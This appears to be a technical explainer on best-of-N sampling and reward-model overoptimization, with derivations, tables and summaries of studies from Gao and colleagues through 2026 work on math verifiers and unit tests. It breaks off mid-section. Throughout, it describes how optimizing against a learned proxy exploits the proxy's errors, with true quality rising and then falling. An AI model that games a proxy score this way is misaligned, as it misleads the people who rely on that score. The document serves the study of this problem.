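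With normally distributed rewards, tilting shifts the bell curve up by tσ² without changing its width, and reaches the ceiling exactly. Best-of-N reaches 91% of that ceiling at N = 4 and 94% at N = 1,000. According to *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), best-of-N approximates a tilt under strong assumptions, with a strength of roughly √(2 log N)/σ for large N. The two distributions still differ in shape, since the best of 1,000 normal draws varies about a third as much as a single draw.

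For win rates, best-of-N comes even closer to the optimum, and the distribution of rewards no longer matters. An answer's chance of beating a fresh one is its score quantile u, so the best distribution tilts by u instead of the reward, multiplying base probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(cu). Best-of-N multiplies them by a factor proportional to u^(N−1), which equals e^((N−1) log u). Near the top of the ranking, log u is almost equal to u − 1, so the two factors are nearly proportional when c is close to N.

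*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives this optimum and finds that best-of-N is at most one percentage point below it. The table also includes a threshold rule that Beirami and colleagues analyzed, which draws answers until one reaches a fixed score. Within each row, all three methods have the same KL divergence.

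| N | KL divergence (nats) | Best possible win rate | Best-of-N | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67.6% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.0% |

The threshold rule has a lower win rate at a given divergence because it treats all answers above the threshold alike. But it wins more often for the same average number of draws. With a threshold at the top 1/64 of answers, it wins 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.5% for best-of-64. An operator with an accurate score and a limited computing budget may therefore prefer the threshold rule.

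### Limits of the near-optimality results

Best-of-N can be far from optimal for average reward when a few rare answers are much better than the rest. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worth 1 point and the rest are worth almost nothing, with slightly different scores. Best-of-16 returns the valuable answer about 0.16% of the time, while a tilted distribution with the same divergence of 1.84 nats would return it about 26% of the time. Best-of-16 still wins 94.1% of comparisons with a fresh answer, but nearly all of its optimization goes into choosing among almost worthless answers.

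Yang and colleagues give conditions under which best-of-N and the tilted distribution become nearly equivalent. They assume that every token is an independent draw from the same distribution and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' scores. If N = e^Δ, where Δ is the divergence allowed in nats, the divergence per token between the two distributions approaches zero as answers get longer, though the total divergence may not.

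This greatly simplifies a language model, whose tokens depend heavily on earlier ones. N must also grow exponentially with the length of the answer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer needs about 22,000 samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, but they ran numerical checks that didn't require long answers. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, best-of-N stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted distribution at every N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, the difference was below 0.5 nats.

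A good tradeoff between quality and KL divergence also does not guarantee few side effects. Gui and colleagues tested this on dialogue and summarization with Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They used an existing reward model both to choose training examples and to judge the results, so the score was accurate by construction. A model they trained to imitate best-of-8 achieved high win rates with little change in the length of its answers. DPO and IPO, two common methods of training on preference pairs, reached comparable win rates only with large side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average length. The estimated KL divergence often did not reflect these changes in length, so such side effects are worth measuring directly.

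All these results assume an accurate score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that how well best-of-N works depends critically on the quality of the proxy reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that with a learned score, best-of-N remains close to optimal for win rate but not for average reward.

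### What selection cannot find

Even with a perfect score, selection can only pick from the answers the base model produces. If a model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-100 has a 1% chance of finding one. A 50% chance takes about 6,900 attempts, and a 95% chance about 30,000. If the model writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, best-of-60,000 succeeds only 0.006% of the time.

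The tilted distribution in the example above does not get around this, even though it returns a one-in-10,000 answer 26% of the time with a KL divergence of only 1.84 nats. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, not how much work it takes to find the answers that one of them makes more likely.

The normal distribution is misleading here because it has no upper limit, which implies that every increase in N brings some further gain. A real model's gains stop once selection reliably finds its best answer. Best-of-N also cannot combine a good opening from one answer with a good ending from another, unless the model happens to write both in one answer. In such cases, improving the base model may be much more efficient than raising N. If its average answer improves by 1.03σ, a single draw is as good on average as best-of-4 was before, and selection can add further gains.

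## What happened when N was raised against a learned reward model?

As N grew, the selected answers first improved and then got worse, while their proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found this in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They chose a formula with two coefficients after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

### What human judges had already found

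Experiments with human judges had shown parts of the curve. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-N tests up to 6.6 nats. When they selected outputs by ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, quality appeared to peak at a smaller N than with any of their three reward models, and it seemed to decline much faster afterwards. This fits the idea that a worse proxy fails sooner under selection.

The clearest decline in quality from optimizing against a learned score came from reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavier optimization labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated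 with the labelers' preferences. A model at a KL divergence of about 250 nats wrote long, poor summaries full of idiosyncrasies, although they still gave the rough gist of the post. Best-of-N could not feasibly reach that divergence, because it would take about e^251 samples.

WebGPT tested N only up to 64, so it covered only the start of the curve. To get a finer curve, Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used its scores to predict what labelers would prefer. The predictions were good over this range, but the team expected them to become too optimistic at large N because selection would also overoptimize the second model.

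Nobody had yet measured a full rise and fall in quality as N increased against a learned reward model, mainly because of the cost. Quality changes little from one N to the next, and fitting a curve takes many measurements. For example, telling a 68% preference from a 66% one with reasonable confidence takes about 4,400 human comparisons at each of the two values of N.

### A reward model in place of the judges

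Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the people with a model. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. They defined its score as the true reward.

The base model was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons. The team held back 10,000 for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy as the scorer and recorded the gold reward of the winners. They left out two even smaller proxies that predicted the preferred answer barely better than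 chance.

Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the base model's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means that an answer is half a standard deviation better than the base model's average. Neither step changes which answer is selected.

The paper shows the winning answer at each N for one prompt, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy reward model used for this example had 12 million parameters. The table paraphrases most of the answers.

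| N | Winning answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

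Best-of-10 found the right answer, a sponge. If the larger batches included the smaller ones, best-of-30 also had the sponge among its candidates, but the proxy gave a higher score to a worse answer. The proxy reward never falls as N grows, while the gold reward jumps up and down. Gao and colleagues point out that a clean trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

### One pool of samples for every N

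Gao and colleagues measured best-of-N with an estimator from the WebGPT paper, which uses one pool of M answers per prompt to estimate the average gold reward of the selected answer for every N up to M. Measuring best-of-1,000 directly would mean drawing 1,000 answers, recording the gold reward of the selected one, and repeating until the average settled. This would waste most of the samples and require a fresh set for each new N.

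The estimator asks what would happen if a program drew N answers from the pool at random, without drawing any answer twice. It averages over every possible batch of this kind. There are far too many batches to list, but sorting the pool by proxy reward makes listing them unnecessary. Let y₁ be the answer with the lowest proxy reward and y_M the one with the highest. The answer yᵢ wins a batch only if the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Counting those batches and dividing by the number of all batches gives its weight:

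$$\hat{R}_N = \sum_{i=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\; R_{\text{gold}}(y_i).$$

The symbol with i − 1 above N − 1 is the number of ways to choose N − 1 items from i − 1. The weights add up to one because every batch has exactly one winner.

The four answers about the blue sky, with proxy rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, form six pairs. The first answer has the higher proxy reward in three pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the fourth in none. The best-of-2 estimate is therefore 3/6 of the first answer's gold reward, plus 2/6 of the second's and 1/6 of the third's. For best-of-3 there are four possible batches, and the estimate is 3/4 of the first answer's gold reward plus 1/4 of the second's. Nakano and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, for every N.

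The estimator's advantage is largest when N is well below the size of the pool. Cutting a pool of 60,000 answers into separate batches of 1,000 gives only 60 winners to average, whereas the estimator averages over every possible batch of 1,000. When N equals the pool size, the advantage disappears because there is only one possible batch, with one winner. The far end of a measured curve, where a decline would show, can then depend on a single answer per prompt, and only averaging over prompts can reduce the noise. Neighboring points on the curve also share most of their samples, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence than the same number of separate experiments.

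### The fitted law

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N they found that

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where R is the average gold reward of the selected answers and α and β are constants for a given proxy. With no selection, d is zero and so is R, because the base model's average is zero. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies needed a different formula.

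The square root is natural for this purpose because, for small changes to a distribution, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Written in terms of the KL divergence K itself, the law is

$$R = \alpha\sqrt{K} - \beta K.$$

The first term has the same form as the ceiling for an accurate score, σ√(2K). The second term subtracts β for every nat. Because the second term grows linearly and the first only as a square root, the loss eventually outweighs the gain for any positive β. Gao and colleagues found this law empirically, by trying formulas on their measurements, and only afterwards linked the two coefficients to different ways a proxy can fail.

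Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold reward followed the predicted curve. Such advance predictions are rare for formulas found by trial and error. This one is stronger evidence than the original fit, because many formulas with two free coefficients can fit a curve that rises and flattens.

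However, sixty times as many samples raised d, the variable the law uses, by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The test gives good reason to trust the formula between 6 and 10 nats, but much less reason to trust it at 20.

Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It was almost linear in d, but it curved slightly downwards, so a straight line fit poorly. Fitting the gold reward's formula to it gave a much smaller β, and extrapolating those fits to higher divergences gave values that were too low. This matters to an operator who hopes to infer the true reward from the proxy, because the proxy reward keeps rising past the gold reward's peak with no obvious kink there.

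### Where quality peaks and where the gain is gone

The two coefficients determine the whole curve. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad K_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}.$$

Substituting this into the law gives the height of the peak:

$$R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

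A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold reward, but that is the position of the peak.

The gold reward returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where α − βd is zero. This d is twice the value at the peak, and the KL divergence is therefore four times as large. Beyond this point, selection produces worse answers on average than a single draw from the base model.

Because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N, quadrupling the divergence takes far more than four times as many samples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes 147 samples. It returns to its starting value at d = 4, a divergence of 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples.

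| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | βd² | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 3.20 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 16.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Four samples achieve 64% of the peak gain. Plotted against N, the curve is also very flat near its peak, and every N from 30 to 1,000 achieves at least 95% of the peak gain. In this example, an operator who overshot the peak by a factor of seven would lose very little quality and would mostly waste computation. Even best-of-60,000 is much better than no selection. Under this law, quality can therefore decline after the peak and still stay above the base model's level at every N that anyone is likely to use.

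The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.125 doubles the peak reward to 2 and quadruples the divergence at the peak from 4 nats to 16, which moves the peak from 147 samples to 24 million. An experiment that stopped at N = 60,000 would show quality still rising, and readers might conclude that the proxy was safe to optimize. If a curve shows no decline, the peak may lie beyond the largest N tested.

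The formula must also fail at large enough K, because it lets losses grow in proportion to K. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, even the worst possible score cannot lower the average by more than √(2K), or 1.41d. With the invented coefficients, the formula predicts a larger drop than this once K passes about 93 nats. No practical N comes near that value, but the failure is a reason not to treat the formula as a law about unlimited optimization.

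### Larger reward models

The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with proxy size when the base model was fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues describe the trends as approximately logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters shifts a coefficient by roughly the same amount. The coefficient β fell as the proxies grew, so larger proxies lost less gold reward per nat. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

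A logarithmic decline in β cannot continue indefinitely. At some proxy size β would reach zero, and the formula would no longer have a peak. There is little reason to expect that from a proxy for people's preferences, but it would be less surprising in this setup, where the gold model had the same architecture as the largest proxy and only twice as many parameters. A large enough proxy could perhaps imitate the gold model almost perfectly.

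### More training data

Training the proxies on more comparisons also raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimization, although α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing, and selecting by their scores improved gold reward only slightly. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

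Large proxies did not get past the threshold much earlier than small ones, which seems odd. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup. They ruled out the explanation that small datasets give a model too few training steps, because training on new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. A proxy that cannot tell the answers apart has a loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as those four passes, brought it to 0.655.

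The team also tested whether the test loss alone determines how well a proxy withstands selection. If it did, a small proxy trained on a lot of data and a large one trained on little would do equally well at N = 1,000 whenever their losses matched. The results weakly supported this. Such a rule would be convenient because measuring a test loss takes much less compute than running best-of-1,000.

### A larger base model

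Gao and colleagues then kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and compared base models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers before selection and, as expected, gained less from it, because it had less room to improve on the same gold model's scale.

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, although the researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimize much faster as well and peak at a lower divergence. The formula they used for the divergence depends only on N, so the two peaks also came at almost the same number of samples. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which shows how far selection has exploited the proxy's errors, was also nearly identical. A second comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

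If this holds more widely, a team that upgrades its base model could keep roughly the same N and look for a new peak mainly when the reward model changes. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Both models also came from the same family and had the same kind of fine-tuning. A base model with a very different writing style might produce high-scoring mistakes more often or less often at the same N.

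### A model is not a person

The gold model makes mistakes too. For the riddle, it gave the pothole answer a reward of 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, only 0.48. By the experiment's standard, best-of-30,000 therefore did better than best-of-10 on this prompt, though a human judge would probably have disagreed.

The setup measures how poorly a proxy reproduces the gold model's preferences, but not how poorly people's recorded choices reflect what they want, for example when a labeler picks an answer that only looks correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. In a forum summary, they add that the missing part plausibly contains most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. Commenters there distinguish three gaps: between people's intentions and the data, between the data and the reward model, and between the answers seen in training and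 those that appear later. The experiment covers the last two.

In the conference version, published in 2023, Gao and colleagues also warn that the synthetic method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The encouraging fall in β with larger proxies may therefore partly reflect how easily one GPT-3 model learns to copy another, and reward models of people's preferences may improve more slowly with size.

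### Labels without disagreement

The experiment's comparisons contained no noise, because the answer with the higher gold reward always won. Human labelers, by contrast, disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Gao and colleagues tried sampling the labels with probabilities that depended on the scores, but this made the results noisier, so they kept the fixed rule.

There is evidence that disagreement among annotators makes the decline worse. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a simulator that uses language models in place of human annotators. It reports three versions of the same experiment, in which the training labels and final judgments came from people, from a varied pool of 13 simulated annotators, or from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Random errors were also added to the pool's training labels. Each version increased N in best-of-N and the amount of optimization in two training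 methods. As the proxy reward increased, win rates rose and then fell with people and with the varied pool, but did not fall with the single GPT-4 annotator.

GPT-4's labels agreed with the human majority more often than the varied pool's did, and they were more consistent. An extra human judgment differed from a majority vote of three in 35% of cases, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Random errors alone also seemed enough to bring the decline back. *AlpacaFarm* attributes part of the strong overoptimization with human labels to their variability, which makes the reward model less accurate.

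The human version also shows that the rise and fall is not an artifact of using a model as the judge, because people supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. But the plots show best-of-N alongside the two training methods, with win rate plotted against proxy reward, so they do not give a value of N at which quality peaks.

Noise cannot fully explain the decline, because Gao and colleagues saw it with perfectly consistent labels. Their proxies were mostly far smaller than the reward models in *AlpacaFarm*, which had about 7 billion parameters. They also raised N to 60,000, while *AlpacaFarm* normally used 1,024. Better proxies and less selection could each keep a peak from appearing in the results, as in the invented example with the smaller β.

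### One family of models

The original experiment used only models from the GPT-3 family and prompts from the InstructGPT setting. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results in the WebGPT setting but give no figures for them. They also note that their reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, which is another way the synthetic setting could differ from a real one.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with models that anyone can download. The base model was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the AlpacaFarm project, trained on human preferences. The general pattern was the same as in the original.

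Coste and colleagues ran the experiment both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people. When they selected outputs by the average score of five reward models, quality declined with the flipped labels but not with the clean ones.

The replication stopped at N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, because of limited computing power. Generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. Reaching the original experiment's 10 nats would have taken nearly five times as long. The replication supports the shape of the curve, but α and β depend on the proxy and its training data, so a team with a different reward model has to measure them again.

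## Does the decline recur with newer models, more training data and automatic checkers?

The decline recurs with newer models, mainly when the reward model is weak for the task. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, selecting answers with small reward models often made math accuracy lower than not selecting, while larger reward models usually improved it even at N = 8,192. More preference data raises the peak slowly. If a checker only passes or fails each answer, accuracy tends to reach a ceiling instead of falling, and an exact checker removes that ceiling.

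### Up to 300,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of training data affects their curves. Aouad and colleagues looked for one with a larger version of the same design. Their gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has 70 billion parameters. Their proxies were models from a different family, Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest proxy was about a seventeenth of the gold model's size, compared with half in the 2022 experiment.

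The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot arena, about a third of them about coding. The researchers split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs and let the gold model pick the better answer in each, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. For the test, the base model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, which allowed best-of-N up to N = 8,192, or 8.0 nats.

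For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold reward at any N they tested. They then examined how this peak grew with M, the number of comparisons.

### Why data limits the gain

A score can identify good answers only to the extent that its training data contains information about them. Aouad and colleagues use a simplified model to turn this into a bound. In the model, a large collection of possible answers has independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the designer knows only the results of M pairwise comparisons about their rewards.

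M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data says nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The designer can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers that appear in the data. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The ceiling of σ√(2K) for K nats of optimization still applies as well, and together the two limits give

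$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Suppose p = 0.01 and M = 3,000 comparisons. The data then covers about 60 relevant answers, so the ceiling stops rising at log 61, or about 4.1 nats, which best-of-N reaches at N of about 165. With 300,000 comparisons, the data covers about 6,000 relevant answers, and the ceiling rises until 8.7 nats. This hundredfold increase in data raises the final ceiling from 2.9σ to 4.2σ.

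Aouad and colleagues also show that a designer can get close to this bound. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers takes at most M comparisons and gives their complete ranking. Selecting from that ranking yields a gain that grows as √(min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which for large budgets is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. The gain has the same form when the labels are noisy, but reaching it takes more data. In practice, the optimization budget in nats should grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

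The bound alone does not predict a decline. In this model, the ideal score is an answer's expected true reward given the data. If a program selects by that score, the average true reward of the returned answers equals their average score, so it can level off as N grows but cannot fall. Quality can fall only if the learned score for some answers is higher than the data justifies.

The simplified model also differs from the experiment because real reward models generalize from the answers they have seen to similar ones. All 128 test prompts were new, so none of the candidate answers had appeared in a comparison, and the theorem, read literally, would allow no gain. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this generalization, which they do not measure. The formula from the theory is therefore a hypothesis for the experiment to test.

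### How well the formula fits

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a linear function of √(log M) fit peak gold reward across ten training-set sizes with an R² of 0.992. Linear functions of √M and M fit much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. But log M reached 0.990, and a statistical test found no difference between it and √(log M). For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M, with an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

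These two formulas are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over this range, deviating by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice matters more for extrapolation. If the training set grew another hundredfold, to 30 million comparisons, the √(log M) formula would add 59% of the rise seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the log M formula would add 74%. Either way, returns diminish so quickly that more data alone is unlikely to move the peak very far.

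The pattern also held with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the gap in gold reward, which reversed 33.6% of them. The R² for the smallest proxy fell to 0.951, and log M fit slightly better, at 0.954. Replacing best-of-N with an exponentially tilted distribution over the same answers changed the fits very little. The formula held although the gold rewards were not quite normally distributed. For four prompts that the researchers examined, the distributions had longer tails on the low side.

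Each training prompt contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Because the number of comparisons and the number of prompts grew together, we can't tell from this experiment how much each one helped. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The fits also test only the part of the law that depends on data, because each point is the maximum over N. They describe the height of the peak but not the N at which it occurs, and some of the maxima may lie at the largest N tested.

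### Weak and strong reward models on math problems

When questions have known answers, a program can check whether the selected answer is correct, so no gold reward model is needed. Huang and colleagues used three sets of such questions: GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), the college math and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and 512 harder problems from the MATH dataset. Several small language models each wrote about 20,000 answers per question, and the researchers used four reward models to select among them. The weakest reward model, OASST, has 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest, ArmoRM, is based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

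The table shows how much accuracy changed from the base model to best-of-8,192 for two of the base models.

| Base model | Questions | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-based (2B) | Llama-based (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | GSM8K | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | MMLU | −5.6% | +7.6% | +25.4% | +16.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | MATH | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
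| Mistral-7B | MMLU | −1.7% | +12.7% | +37.4% | +22.2% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |

These are relative changes, since accuracy can't rise by 133 percentage points. If a model answered 80% of GSM8K questions correctly without selection, a 5.6% fall would mean 75.5% accuracy, and a 13.1% rise would mean 90.5%.

Huang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of base model and question set. Selecting with the OASST reward model left accuracy below the base model's in nine. The other three reward models raised average accuracy in all 33 of their tests, although some of the gains were within the margin of error. Reward model size did not fully determine the results, since the 3-billion-parameter model did better on MATH than the larger ArmoRM with both base models in the table. The MMLU figures are the least certain because that set has only about 200 questions. For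 example, the 5.6% fall for Phi-3-Mini with OASST has an uncertainty of 5.5 points.

A gain at N = 8,192 does not rule out a higher peak at a smaller N. With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell, but with some of the better reward models it kept rising over the whole range. This can happen when the reward model scores a correct answer above every wrong one, as ArmoRM did with Gemma-2-2B's answers to one GSM8K question. Raising N on that question makes a correct answer nearly certain, at least within the sampled pool.

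### A decline before N = 512

Quality can also fall at values of N that an ordinary operator might use. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) selected among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, again with OASST as the scorer. Best-of-512 applies only 5.2 nats of optimization pressure. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Accuracy also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

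Yu and colleagues also tried two reward models of a similar size from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. With both models, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N increased, and both performed worse than OASST.

One of the wrong answers OASST favored was a long, step-by-step solution to a problem about laundry. It scored in the top 0.2%, but it contained an arithmetic slip and ignored the required format for the final number. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from formatting errors rather than worse reasoning. Those errors would still matter to an operator whose software needs the specified format, but they would be weaker evidence about the reward model's ability to recognize good mathematics.

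### Larger recent reward models

Larger recent reward models do not remove the problem either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) tested six reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all near the top of the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2. These models scored an existing collection of answers to math and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a base model.

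As N grew, the chance that the batch contained at least one correct answer rose quickly, but best-of-N accuracy often rose more slowly, leveled off or fell. Accuracy fell particularly often with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, one of the largest of the six scorers, so a large model with a good benchmark result can still be a poor scorer at high N.

Yano and colleagues divide the possible curves into four shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. The first step, from one answer to two, is easy to analyze. Let p be the base model's accuracy on the problem, and w the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Best-of-2 returns a correct answer if both draws are correct, or if exactly one is and it has the higher score:

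$$\text{accuracy of best-of-2} = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w.$$

This is greater than p exactly when w is greater than one half. A team can estimate w from a modest number of labeled answers, and reward-model benchmarks test something similar. But w is of little use for predicting the result at N = 1,000, which depends on whether the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Both are extremes of their score distributions. In Yano and colleagues' data, correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores were often more spread out.

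Under this analysis, accuracy on a single problem approaches either 100% or zero as more samples are drawn, unless the extreme scores of correct and wrong answers are almost perfectly balanced. An average over many problems can hide this. If selection eventually succeeds on 40% of problems and fails on the rest, average accuracy levels off at 40%, even while accuracy on individual problems is still rising or falling. A flat average is therefore weak evidence that more sampling does no harm.

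### Can the curve turn more than once?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as N increases. The reward can therefore only rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. If the theorem holds, an operator who finds a peak can stop searching, because quality would not recover at a larger N.

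However, the theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers in the bottom half of the score ranking are wrong, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are correct, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are wrong, and the top 0.01% are correct. The selected answer is then correct 49% of the time with a single draw, about 90% with best-of-10, only about 10% with best-of-1,000, and almost always with best-of-100,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if average true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is plausible for many reward models, but a team would have to check it.

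Khalaf and colleagues also trained small proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. They followed the open-model design of Coste and colleagues, with and without flipping 25% of the labels, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The true reward rose and then fell in only some runs. The random seed and the training data can affect whether a peak appears, so a curve measured on one reward model may not hold for another, even one with the same architecture.

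### Checkers that only pass or fail an answer

A pass-or-fail checker gives every passing answer the same score. Best-of-N with random tie-breaking therefore returns a random passing answer if there is one, and otherwise a random failing one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes this selection when the checker makes mistakes. Process reward models score each step of a solution separately, but the paper simplifies these scores to a single pass or fail.

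Let p be the base model's accuracy, α the share of wrong answers that pass, and β the share of correct answers that fail. A random answer passes with probability q = p(1−β) + (1−p)α, so a batch of N contains at least one passing answer with probability 1 − (1−q)^N. The share of passing answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

The share of passing answers that are correct does not depend on N. Once a batch almost always contains a passing answer, accuracy levels off at that share. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers but never passes wrong ones, the ceiling is 100%, and the operator only needs more draws to reach it. Accuracy stays below 100% if the checker sometimes passes wrong answers, however many draws the operator takes.

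The ceiling also depends on the base model. If the model gives correct answers less often, a larger share of the answers that pass the same checker will be wrong.

### Weak programmers and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for programs selected by unit tests. They used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose tests are incomplete. They counted a program as correct only if it also passed a much larger hidden set of tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

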